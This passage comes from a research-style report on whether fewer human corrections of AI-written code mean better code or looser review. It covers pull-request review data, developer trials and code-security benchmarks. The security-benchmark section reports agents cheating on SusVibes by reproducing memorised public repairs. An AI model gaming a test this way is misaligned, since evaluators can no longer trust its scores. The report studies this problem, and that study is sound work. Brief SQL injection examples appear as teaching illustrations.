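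Silent reading is a less likely explanation for very fast merges. In projects that received both agent-written and human-written pull requests, Russo found that 9.6% of the agent-written ones were merged within two minutes without any review or comment, compared with 2.9% of the human-written ones. Few people can review a substantial change that quickly. But the owner of a project may have run the agent on their own computer, read the result there and opened the pull request as a formality. Project owners and members launched at least 44% of the agent-written changes in Russo's comparison and wrote 28% of the human-written ones.

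Russo also found that whether an agent's pull request gets any review or comment depends mainly on the project. An average across projects can therefore change a lot when different projects join the sample, even if review habits within each project stay the same. Yu and colleagues avoid some of this problem by following individual reviewers, but they don't hold the project fixed either.

The best evidence on trends comes from *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), and it shows the opposite of what we would expect from habituation. The paper covers the full pull request history of 2,860 GitHub projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, projects merged more than half of agent-written changes without human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady 14% for human-written changes. The median time before merging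 an agent's change also grew, from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours.

If these figures describe checking in general, *v* rose from under 50% to 88%. If the error rate and detection rate had stayed the same, corrections per change would then have risen by at least three quarters. A fall in corrections over those months would have to come from fewer errors or less careful reading, because people were examining more of the work.

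The two studies can both be right. More changes may now get a review while each experienced reviewer gives them less attention. The studies also cover different periods, since AIDev ends soon after unreviewed merges began to decline. That decline may come from relatively few projects, because the typical project merged almost no changes without review in any month.

Agarwal and colleagues warn that choosing a different reasonable definition can reverse their results. In 40.1% of a typical project's agent-written changes, the only person involved was the developer who had launched the agent. In another 25.4%, somebody else took part. Someone other than the author therefore reviewed 65.5% of the changes if the agent counts as the author, but only 25.4% if it counts as the developer's tool. The figure for human-written changes is 48.0%, so independent review is more common for agents' work under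 the first definition and about half as common under the second.

The stricter definition also explains why more recent figures look worse. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) found that in May and June 2026, 44.3% of 230 merged agent pull requests had no human reviewer other than the author. Agarwal and colleagues' 12% leaves out changes on which only the author commented, so the higher figure doesn't show that the improvement has reversed.

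Projects also seem to choose which changes to review. Agarwal and colleagues found that in projects that merged some changes unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests went in without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. This roughly fits the checking rule if a mistake in a test usually does less harm than a mistake in the program. But a bad test can let later errors through, so it may do more harm than it seems.

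### How deeply people read

A recorded review can be a careful reading or a glance. Agarwal and colleagues used language models to help sort 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, looking for reasons why how closely reviewers read might change. In the most common account, agents produce more code than reviewers can read closely, so reviewers skim, and some lose the motivation to review well. Surveys of review capacity describe similar pressure.

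Another possible explanation is that agents write clean, conventional code, which can make reviewers less suspicious. One practitioner described senior engineers "rubber-stamping code that looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs". If that is common, better style alone can lower the correction rate, because people would have fewer reasons to object to correct work and would also notice a smaller share of the real faults. Other practitioners reported the opposite reaction, saying they read AI code like the work of an overconfident beginner.

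These are opinions, and people with a bad experience or a product to sell are more likely to publish theirs. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 239 practitioners described themselves as fairly demanding. They said they wanted an explanation, evidence beyond passing tests and a person who would answer for the code afterwards before they would put effort into reviewing AI-written changes. The paper also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. This suggests that reviewers don't approve whatever they are given, though it doesn't show whether they have become less careful over time.

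### METR's maintainers and a fixed standard

To find out whether the code improved, the same people could judge old and new work without knowing which is which. METR came close to this in a March 2026 study, in which four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 agent-written changes to three open-source projects. The changes came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. They were solutions to tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues graded by automated tests. For its main result, METR took the changes that passed the tests and asked which ones the maintainers would merge.

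Maintainers disagree with one another and with themselves, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers didn't know where any change came from. They accepted only 68% of these merged changes, which METR used as the baseline. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, METR divides 34% by 68% and reports 50%. After this correction, about half of the agent changes that had passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

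In the correction formula, *f* is the share of good work that reviewers reject, and the baseline gives an estimate of 32%. Dividing by 68% corrects for those rejections but assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accept 10% of bad changes and 34 of 100 changes get through, only about 41 are good enough, not 50. The baseline is also uncertain because it rests on 47 changes. Its margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the corrected figure of 50% could be anywhere from 42% to 62%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Some maintainers may also have recognised changes that their project had already merged, which would make the baseline too high and the agents look worse.

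Maintainers could reject a change because it didn't solve the problem, broke other code, was badly written, or ignored the project's conventions. The last two aren't functional faults, so half is an upper estimate of how many of these changes had functional faults that a maintainer could see. The result still shows that someone who merges whatever passes the tests will accept a lot of work that a maintainer would send back.

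The comparison between models is more useful than the average for explaining why corrections fall. The maintainers reviewed all five models' work without knowing which model had produced it, so growing trust in newer models couldn't have raised those models' scores. METR also checked whether the maintainers became harsher or more lenient when they saw the same issue again, and found no sign of either. So when a later model scores higher, it's probably because its code is better.

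Later models did better, but not steadily. The share of attempts that maintainers would merge rose a lot from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. It barely rose with Claude Opus 4 in May, although more of the failed attempts passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality.

The period that Yu and colleagues studied includes the months between February and May. If Copilot and Devin improved as little as Claude did by this standard, better code would explain only part of the rise in approvals, which gives habituation some support. That support is weak because METR tested neither agent and based its result for each model on only a few dozen changes. The companies behind Copilot and Devin could also have switched to a better model or improved the surrounding software at any time.

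METR's setting was also artificial. The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to feedback, whereas in a real pull request they can. The maintainers worked on old issues without their usual automated checks, and METR told them to ignore missing tests. The human-written solutions changed only 17 lines on average, so the results may not carry over to the large changes agents now make. METR doesn't regard the rejections as evidence of a limit on what the models can do, since better instructions might have prevented many of them.

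### Re-reviewing the approved changes

The same method could test habituation directly. Researchers could take changes that the 400 reviewers approved early and late, remove the dates and the agents' names, and give them to a panel of maintainers in random order. Assuming reviewers never rejected good work, the table shows what the panel would have to find per 100 changes.

| | Faulty changes | Caught by reviewers | Approved | Faulty among the approved |
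|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early reviews | 40 | 30 | 70 | 10 (14%) |
| Later, better code | 20 | 15 | 85 | 5 (6%) |
| Later, less checking | 40 | 15 | 85 | 25 (29%) |

In both later rows, reviewers approve 85 changes and object to 15, so the two would look the same on GitHub. The panel could still tell them apart, even if it noticed only half of the remaining faults, because it would find faults in about 7% of the early approvals and in either 3% or 15% of the later ones.

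This works only if the panel is equally good at spotting faults in earlier and later code. If newer agents make fewer obvious mistakes and more subtle ones, even a fixed panel will miss a larger share of the faults in later code, and the code will seem to have improved more than it did. The panel is most likely to miss latent flaws such as security weaknesses.

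## Controlled trials of developers working with AI assistants

A controlled trial can measure both the quality of code and how confident people are in it. A panel that re-reads old pull requests can judge the code, but not how sure the original reviewers were when they approved it. In a trial, researchers randomly choose who gets an AI assistant, give everyone the same programming tasks, and ask participants how good they think their code is. The researchers then check the code for faults. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups can't arise from careful or skilled people having chosen to use the assistant.

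Most of these trials compare developers with an AI assistant to developers without one. The Anthropic engineers who now correct Claude less had an assistant all along, so the trials can't directly explain why their corrections fell. But they can test whether people overrate AI-assisted work, and whether using AI makes people worse at finding its errors.

### Less secure code, more confidence in it

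In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people five short programming tasks, each with a common security pitfall. Thirty-three participants had an AI assistant running codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, and the other 14 worked without one. About two thirds of the participants were undergraduates. Everyone had up to two hours and could search the web.

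| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in the language C | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant did worse on the first four tasks. They were more likely to use trivial encryption methods, such as swapping each letter for another. For signing, the assistant often chose libraries whose documentation warns that they are insecure. One participant added a missing import to the assistant's code, wrote some tests and submitted the code after it passed. The code had a latent flaw, but the tests checked only that it worked.

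The statistical evidence is weaker than the table suggests. When Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and adjusted for experience, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. No single task met the stricter threshold the researchers set because they were testing several. They also report that 36% of the assistant group left the database open to SQL injection attacks, compared with 7% of the others. But their results table implies that the second figure should be 21%, and with only 14 people in that group, the gap between 36% and 21% could easily be chance.

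On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it. Among those whose encryption was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without. The size of that gap is unreliable because only two people in the group without the assistant wrote insecure encryption. The consistent direction across all five tasks is better evidence, though it all comes from the same 47 people.

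Comparing these ratings with the researchers' verdicts directly measures how well developers' trust is calibrated. Suppose 50 of every 100 first drafts are insecure, whether or not developers use an assistant. If 30 of those 50 developers suspect a problem, check again and fix it when working alone, but only 15 do with an assistant, corrections halve even though the drafts are no better. Because the researchers count the flaws themselves, they wouldn't mistake that drop for an improvement in the model.

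Confidence is only a proxy for checking. Perry and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence after each task, so a high rating could come from someone who had checked thoroughly and missed the flaw. But people who wrote secure answers trusted the assistant less than those who wrote insecure ones, and 87% of the secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had suggested. Doubt may have led people to check, or people who understood security may have both doubted the assistant more and known what to fix.

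### A smaller effect in a different task

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found little harm. They randomly assigned students to write a shopping-list program in C with or without suggestions from code-cushman-001, another OpenAI model that is now obsolete. The students had two weeks to complete 11 functions, and 58 of the 105 who signed up submitted code, 29 in each group. Three of the researchers spent 22 hours reading the submissions together without knowing which group each came from.

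The researchers tested whether the assisted group's rate of severe security bugs per line was at most 10% higher than the unassisted group's. The result was statistically significant for functions that compiled (p = 0.04) and narrowly missed significance for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). The assisted group's average rate was lower in both cases. Per compiling function, however, severe bugs were slightly more common with the assistant, at 2.21 compared with 2.09.

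The assisted students also wrote more functions that compiled, 204 compared with 139 for the unassisted students. Those functions contained 451 severe bugs, compared with 290, so the total rose by more than half even though the rate barely changed.

The tasks probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. In the encryption and signing tasks, people had to choose a safe method or library, and those without an assistant may have learned which was safe while searching the web. In the C program, most mistakes came from careless handling of memory, which students and models both got wrong. The assisted students wrote 60% of the lines themselves and introduced 63% of the bugs, so the model's suggestions were about as buggy as their own code. Perry and colleagues also set one C task, and it was the only one of their tasks where the assistant did no clear harm.

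The tools differed too. The suggestions in the C study were short, and students accepted or rejected them as they typed, whereas Perry and colleagues' participants could copy a complete answer. Differences between the participants are a less likely explanation because both groups were mostly students, although the C students had far more time. The groups were also small, so chance may explain part of the difference in results.

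### Professionals and newer assistants

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 professional Java developers. Each did one task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. One task was to set up an encrypted connection, and the other was to get a user's permission to read their Gmail inbox. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, a model now well behind the best. Developers wrote working code more often with Copilot, especially on the harder task, but their code wasn't significantly more secure.

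All the developers knew the researchers would grade security, yet only two mentioned it in their prompts. Many didn't realise their finished code was insecure. People also misjudge code they write alone, so overconfidence can be attributed to AI only where it exceeds the control group's, as it did in Perry and colleagues' trial.

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial with 159 developers, most of them freelancers. The team assigned 53 to the free version of Google's Gemini, 53 to the paid version and 53 to no AI, and asked everyone to build a small web application with user accounts. Two researchers scored each application for five common weaknesses. Security didn't differ significantly between the groups, but developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code. The team had chosen the sample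 size to detect a medium effect, so they could have missed a small one.

The trials of newer assistants therefore didn't find the large security losses seen in 2022, though neither trial tested current models or coding agents that work alone. Mousavi and colleagues' result suggests how a model can improve while more errors go unnoticed. Suppose 30 of 100 programs visibly fail and 40 others run well but have a security flaw. A better assistant cuts the failures to 10 and turns the other 20 into working programs, half with a security flaw. Developers who correct only visible failures now make 10 corrections instead of 30. The assistant has improved, but 50 flawed programs get through instead of 40.

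### Does using AI weaken the skill of finding its errors?

People can also miss more errors because they have learned less about the code. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

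The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which the paper reports as a 17% gap, or two grade points. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01), which is fairly large for a single short session. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, had previously estimated from usage data that AI can speed up some tasks by 80%, but people in this trial had to learn something new.

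The gap was largest on the quiz questions about debugging, which means finding and diagnosing errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them on their own. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score, but debugging is the skill closest to the detection rate, *d*. The quiz didn't measure detection rates directly, so the effect on reviewers could be much smaller or larger.

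How participants used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Four handed over all the coding and scored 39% on average. Four others kept asking the assistant to fix or verify their code, scored 24% and were the slowest. Seven asked only conceptual questions, wrote the code themselves and scored 65%. Two had the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood, and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and because participants chose their own approach, the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions.

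The people who relied on the assistant to verify their code scored low. A count of checks would have included theirs, but they may have learned little that would help them notice when the assistant was wrong.

The trial measured how well people learned an unfamiliar library within about an hour. It didn't test whether experienced engineers lose skills they already have, as some at Anthropic fear. It also didn't test whether coding agents reduce learning more than the trial's chat assistant did. Shen and Tamkin expect that they do, which is plausible, because people using agents have to think through fewer questions.

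Evidence from outside programming points weakly in the same direction. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which some could pay for AI help. Their average reward rose by 1.95 with no AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. The gap between no AI and cheap AI wasn't statistically significant at the usual level, even on a one-sided test.

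One small trial, *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), included a coding agent. In April and May 2025, 20 students used both Copilot and OpenHands, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the agent, they got 35% more of the work right and spent about half as much time on it themselves. The students must have contributed something, because the researchers had chosen tasks that agents couldn't solve alone. But the students had trouble understanding what the agent had produced. These results fit both explanations for falling corrections, since the agent got more right while its users were less able to judge its work.

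### Can another developer work with the code?

If people let poor AI-assisted code through, the next developer to change it should have a harder time. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two stages with 151 participants, nearly all professionals. In the first stage, developers added a feature to a Java web application, producing 39 solutions with AI and 37 without. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned these solutions to 75 new developers, who had to extend them without AI.

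The new developers took a median of 136 minutes to extend AI-assisted code and 173 minutes to extend code written without AI. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56), and the true effect of AI assistance could plausibly be anywhere from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Automated code-quality scores did not differ significantly either.

The trial found no sign that AI-assisted code is harder to maintain, but it wasn't large enough to rule out a modest problem. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 developers in the second stage but had 75, which gave them an 80% chance of detecting a fairly large effect and only a 17% chance of detecting a small one. About half of all participants interrupted their work, so many of the task times are their own estimates. Developers in the first stage used AI or not according to their preference, and the researchers had to adjust for differences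 in skill.

The tools dated from late 2024, and nobody handed the whole first task to an autonomous agent. One participant who used the AI as heavily as possible added 10,788 lines, while nobody working without AI added more than 660. Most of the extra lines were comments, tests and a styling library, and the code scored well for quality. A typical solution was small enough for the next developer to read, which may not be true of what agents write now. The researchers also discarded every solution that failed the acceptance tests, and a latent flaw would not necessarily slow down the next developer.

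### AI-written reviews and serious bugs

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) tested whether a second opinion from an AI system could compensate for a lower detection rate. Professional developers reviewed programs containing planted issues. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), the AI-written reviews led developers to find more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. The developers saved no time and were no more confident in their work.

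The reviews also changed where people looked. A reviewer who spends longer on the places the AI has marked has less time for the rest of the program, which may be where the serious bugs are. The count of corrections can then mislead in the opposite direction from before. If a reviewer now finds six minor issues instead of four, and still one serious one, corrections have risen by 40% but the same number of serious bugs escape.

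The trial may have missed a modest benefit. About three in four of its planted issues didn't affect the program's visible behavior, which is the usual mix in code review. If most of the serious issues were in the remaining quarter, each reviewer had few serious issues to find. The participants had also never used an automated review tool and may not have known when to trust it.

The models behind such reviews have improved since. Yang and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 47.7% of the bugs within its five most important comments. Claude Opus 5, about five months later, caught 71.9%. The best AI reviewer found 64.2% of the bugs that the original review missed and that came to light only after the merge. AI reviewers did worse on one large company's private code, with drops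 of up to 25.5%.

These AI reviewers found severe bugs more easily than minor ones, so the 2024 result may not hold for them. But Yang and colleagues tested the models without developers. A bug that an AI reviewer reports still stays in the code if the developer dismisses the comment, and a developer who expects the AI to find everything may read less of the code. Only a new trial with people can show whether current AI reviewers increase the share of bugs that developers and AI catch together as much as the benchmark suggests.

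### Feeling faster

Developers can misjudge AI's effect even on their own working time. Between February and June 2025, METR studied experienced open-source developers working on their own projects and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (plausible range 2% to 39%). Wu and colleagues point out that the developers nevertheless believed AI had made them faster.

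The slowdown in the first trial is probably out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less, though both uncertainty ranges include zero. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, so developers who feel faster may now be right.

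The earlier misjudgment still matters for interpreting a drop in corrections. A missed bug is harder to notice than slow work, because nothing reveals it at the time. So an engineer's impression that Claude makes fewer mistakes is weak evidence that it does, even if the engineer is experienced and sincere.

Many developers no longer want to work without AI, even for pay, which also caused problems for METR's second trial and will affect other trials. Of the developers surveyed, 30% to 50% had held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. A trial could avoid most of this by giving everyone AI and varying only the model, without telling them which one they had. It would also be closer to what happened at Anthropic, where the assistant changed from one model to the next. If researchers then scored the code themselves, they could count how many of each model's errors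 the developers had caught.

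## Security tests of code written by models

Researchers can also test models without involving developers, by giving each new model the same programming tasks and scoring every answer with the same tools. No one has to decide how closely to read the code, so trust, fatigue and workload can't affect the score. It therefore estimates the error rate, *e*, independently of the checking and detection rates. If a later model scores higher, it either writes better code or was trained on the answers.

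The estimate covers only the errors the tools look for, on tasks the researchers chose. The method suits security weaknesses because most are latent flaws.

### Copilot's suggestions in 2021

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, tested GitHub Copilot when it was new and could only suggest code as a programmer typed. They prepared 89 short, unfinished programs, each of which a careless programmer could complete insecurely, and asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each. Of the 1,689 resulting programs that compiled, about 40% contained the weakness the task targeted.

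That figure combines three sets of tasks. The rate was 44% for common software weaknesses, 37% for variations on one database task and 28% for hardware designs, so a different mix of tasks would have given a different overall rate.

The researchers scored most of the programs with CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner, and the rest by hand. They counted a program as vulnerable only if it definitely contained the targeted weakness, and ignored other weaknesses. They didn't test whether the programs worked, so some of the flaws were in code a developer would have thrown away.

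Copilot's completions of the database task depended heavily on the surrounding code. Six of 25 completions of the original version were vulnerable. When the researchers added "in a secure manner" to the instructions, 10 of 25 were vulnerable, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the file already contained a safe database function, none of 18 completions was vulnerable, and when it contained an unsafe one, 17 of 18 were. Two teams using the same model could therefore get very different error rates, and a team that cleaned up its old code might get better suggestions without a better model.

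### Veracode's flat average

Copilot's 2021 model is long obsolete. Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning software, has been testing newer models on a fixed set of 80 tasks since 2025. Each task is a single function with some code missing and a comment describing what that code should do. The model can fill the gap securely or insecurely, and the prompt doesn't mention security. The tasks cover four programming languages and four weaknesses, with five tasks for each combination. Veracode checks the results with its own scanner.

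Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) reported an average security pass rate of 55%. Its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (July 2026) reported 56%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest of the 11 newly tested models, at 68%. Meanwhile, the share of answers that compile has risen from about 50% in 2023 to nearly 100%.

It isn't clear which models the 56% covers. Veracode calls it the average across more than 100 models, but also reports averages of 51% for coding models and 52% for general-purpose ones, which can't combine to 56%. The figure fits the 11 new models. Six of them scored between 50% and 53%, and eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* reports that the two runners-up scored 62%, so the average of all 11 must be between 54% and 58%. The 20 recent models Veracode listed in October 2025 averaged about 57%, so the score looks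 flat on that comparison too.

The average is flat, but pass rates vary widely by type of weakness. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives pass rates of 83% for database queries and 87% for encryption. The rate is only 15% for cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs code that a visitor typed in, and 12% for log injection, in which a visitor's text corrupts a program's records. For queries and encryption, the secure choice is always right. For the other two, the model has to know which data came from a visitor, but Veracode's tasks leave out the rest of the program, which would show this.

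A model that got every query and encryption task right, but did no better than average on cross-site scripting and log injection, would score 57%. Scores in the fifties therefore leave little room for progress on the query and encryption tasks, where models have the information they need. GPT-5 Mini reached 72% in October 2025, though, so it must have passed at least 44% of the tasks on the other two weaknesses, perhaps by cleaning data whether or not it needed to.

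The top score in Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) fell from 72% to 68%, a difference of about three tasks out of 80. The report concludes that even the best model got worse, but the two scores belong to different models.

### A database query that passes its tests

Suppose a developer asks for a function that looks up a user by ID number. A model could write either of these lines in Python:

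```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = " + user_id)
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = ?", (user_id,))
```

Both versions pass the developer's two tests, returning the right record for user 7 and nothing for a user who doesn't exist. But the first line inserts the visitor's input directly into the database command, so a visitor who types something other than a number may be able to change what the database does, such as making it return other people's records. This is called SQL injection. The second line sends the command and the value separately, so the database treats the value only as data.

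A developer could find the flaw without attempting an attack, by typing an ordinary word instead of a number. The first version would produce an error, and the second would find no user. But people who test a feature by using it as intended have no reason to type a word there.

It therefore helps to split the error rate in two. Let *a* be the share of outputs with an error that shows when the program runs normally, and *b* the share that run correctly but contain a latent flaw. For someone who checks only by running the program,

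corrections = *a* × *v* × *d*

escaped defects = *a* × (1 − *v* × *d*) + *b*

If a new model lowers *a*, this user makes fewer corrections for a good reason, because fewer programs fail. But the first formula doesn't include *b*, so *b* could halve or double without changing the correction rate.

There is also reason to expect *a* to fall faster than *b*. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) argues that companies train models mainly on whether code works, and that secure and insecure code often behave the same on typical inputs. If so, training fails to correct the same errors that users miss when they only run the program.

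### Testing function and security on the same task

Veracode doesn't test whether the code works, so its scores can't show how *a* and *b* change together. Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) measured both in *BaxBench*. They had 11 models write the server side of 28 small web applications in each of 14 programming frameworks, 392 tasks in all. They ran functional tests on each program, then tried to break into it with attacks that security experts had prepared, and succeeded against about half of the working programs. OpenAI's o1 produced the most working programs (60%), but o3-mini produced the most that were both working and secure (35%).

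*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests coding agents on SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task is a feature that a person first wrote with a security flaw that was later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again. One set of tests checked whether the new code worked, and another, based on the fix, whether it had the same flaw. The agent with the most working solutions, SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4, wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%. About four in five of its working solutions contained the flaw.

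Someone who checks code only by running it could accept more insecure code after switching to a newer model. With the OpenHands agent, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro raised the share of solutions that worked from 19.9% to 50.5%, but the share that both worked and were secure rose only from 8.1% to 10.8%. Working but insecure solutions therefore rose from about 12 to about 40 per 100 tasks.

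A better model also solves harder tasks, which may be harder to make secure. Zhao and colleagues allowed for this by comparing models only on tasks that all of them had solved. On those tasks, 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 30.4% of the older Gemini 2.5 Pro's, averaged over three agents. Each agent had at most a few dozen such tasks, so the gap may be partly chance, but it is no evidence that the newer model's security had kept up with its ability to write working code.

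Endor Labs, which sells security tools for AI-written code, runs an extended version of SusVibes on new agents. The table shows September 2026 results per 100 tasks, which Compagna reported in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026) and *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (2026).

| Agent and model | Doesn't work | Works but insecure | Works and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.4 | 47.5 | 20.1 |
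| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 17.9 | 48.0 | 34.1 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 26.3 | 41.3 | 32.4 |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 12.8 | 49.8 | 37.4 |

A developer who ran every solution, rejected the failures and kept the rest would make 45% fewer corrections after switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but would keep as many insecure solutions as before. After a switch from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1, corrections would halve and the number of insecure solutions kept would rise from about 41 to 50. These results fit Anthropic's conclusion that Claude writes code that works, but that conclusion does not cover whether the working code is secure.

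The comparison is less bleak if the developer has the agent retry each failed task until it works. Among working solutions, 70% of GPT-5.6 Sol's are insecure, compared with 58% of GPT-6 Astra's. If retries are insecure as often as first attempts, 100 finished features would include about 70 insecure ones with the older model and 58 with the newer one. That is an improvement, but a much smaller one than one would expect from the fall in corrections. For the two Claude models, the insecure share of working solutions barely changes, from 56% to 57%.

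Over a longer period, security has improved. In Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, 45.3% of the solutions from Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 worked in February 2026 and 6.1% were also secure, so 87% of the working solutions were insecure. With Fable 5.1, 57% of the working solutions were insecure. Failures that a user would see fell by more than three quarters between the two tests. Endor Labs changed its tasks and scoring in between, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain, but visible errors seem to have fallen much faster than latent flaws.

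Users may trust the code too much, because they learn how reliable an agent is mostly from the failures they see. Someone who sees Fable 5.1 fail on one task in eight may reasonably conclude that most of its code no longer needs reading. The overconfidence in Perry and colleagues' trial suggests that users don't compensate by worrying more about security.

### Why Endor Labs finds progress and Veracode doesn't

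One reason is probably that an agent can read the rest of the project, while Veracode gives the model one function and no tools. From the rest of the project, the agent may learn which data comes from visitors or how earlier code handled the same problem.

A team can also get more secure code from the same model by changing the software around it. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Fable 5 ranked in the middle of the table with Claude Code but produced working and secure solutions to 29% of the tasks with Cursor, an AI code editor.

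Some of the progress may also come from memory, since the repairs in SusVibes are public and a model may have seen them in training. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes solutions that reproduced long comments from the original repair word for word. Endor Labs confirmed 182 cases of cheating across its tests, 137 of which involved remembered repairs. After Endor Labs corrected for cheating and scoring errors, the secure share for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code fell from 23.5% to 14.5%.

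Compagna found no confirmed cheating in GPT-6 Astra's run. That makes memory a less likely explanation for its 14-point gain over GPT-5.6 Sol, but still a possible one, because it is hard to catch a model that rewrites a remembered repair in its own words. A remembered repair helps a developer who faces the same problem, but not with new code.

### Tempting tasks and imperfect scoring

All of these researchers chose tasks that invite insecure answers, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work. If one in 20 of a team's changes has a pitfall like those in SusVibes, and 58% of the agent's working solutions to such tasks are insecure, about 3 in 100 changes would contain such a flaw. The choice of tasks matters less when comparing models, because they are all tested on the same ones.

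SusVibes can't show whether people would do better than models, because it only includes features that the first developer wrote with a security flaw. Another developer might have avoided it. Neither Pearce and colleagues nor Veracode had people do their tasks. A human baseline is essential for deciding whether AI-written code is less secure than human code, but not for deciding whether a newer model makes fewer errors than an older one.

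Scanners can flag safe code and miss insecure code. Veracode says it chose weaknesses that its scanner detects very accurately, but it didn't check the results by hand. Vero and colleagues avoided scanners for this reason and attacked the programs instead. A successful attack proves that a program is insecure, but attacks can miss vulnerabilities, so their result probably understates the problem.

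The tests in SusVibes could reject a secure solution that worked differently from the original repair. Zhao and colleagues checked every security test by hand and rewrote those that depended on one particular solution. Endor Labs later found that its scoring had passed a few solutions that failed the security test and failed others that passed it. Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* recommends treating each score as uncertain by 2 to 3 points, so the 47.5 and 48.0 in the table are effectively equal.

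Veracode and Endor Labs both sell to companies that worry about insecure code, which is a good reason to distrust their headlines. It is probably not a good reason to distrust the basic finding, because the two university-led benchmarks found flaws in an even larger share of working code than Veracode did. Endor Labs also reported large security gains for the newest models, although a less favorable result would have helped its sales more.

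### Asking for secure code

Vero and colleagues tested whether models write more secure code when asked to. A general reminder to follow good security practice considerably helped the three reasoning models they examined, which work through a problem before answering, but made no significant difference to the others. When the prompt instead listed the specific weaknesses to avoid, every model produced its highest share of programs that both worked and were secure, although the share that worked at all generally fell. A developer would rarely be able to write such a list in advance.

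In SusVibes, the 11.8% result already includes a general reminder about security. Zhao and colleagues tried two stronger methods with the same agent and model:

| Instructions | Works | Works and secure | Insecure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Agent first lists likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% | 71% |
| Researchers name the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 73% |

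Even when the agent was told exactly which type of weakness to avoid, nearly three quarters of its working solutions were insecure. When it had to predict the weaknesses itself, it listed about seven types per task, although usually only one applied, and it still missed at least a third of the types that did apply. Claude Sonnet 4 is an old model, and newer ones may make better use of such instructions.

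The agent told to list likely weaknesses also got fewer features to work. The correction rate would therefore make this safer method look worse. With the instruction, a user who checked the code only by running it would have made more corrections (50 per 100 tasks instead of 43), even though they would have kept fewer insecure solutions (about 36 instead of 45).

### Adding a second AI review

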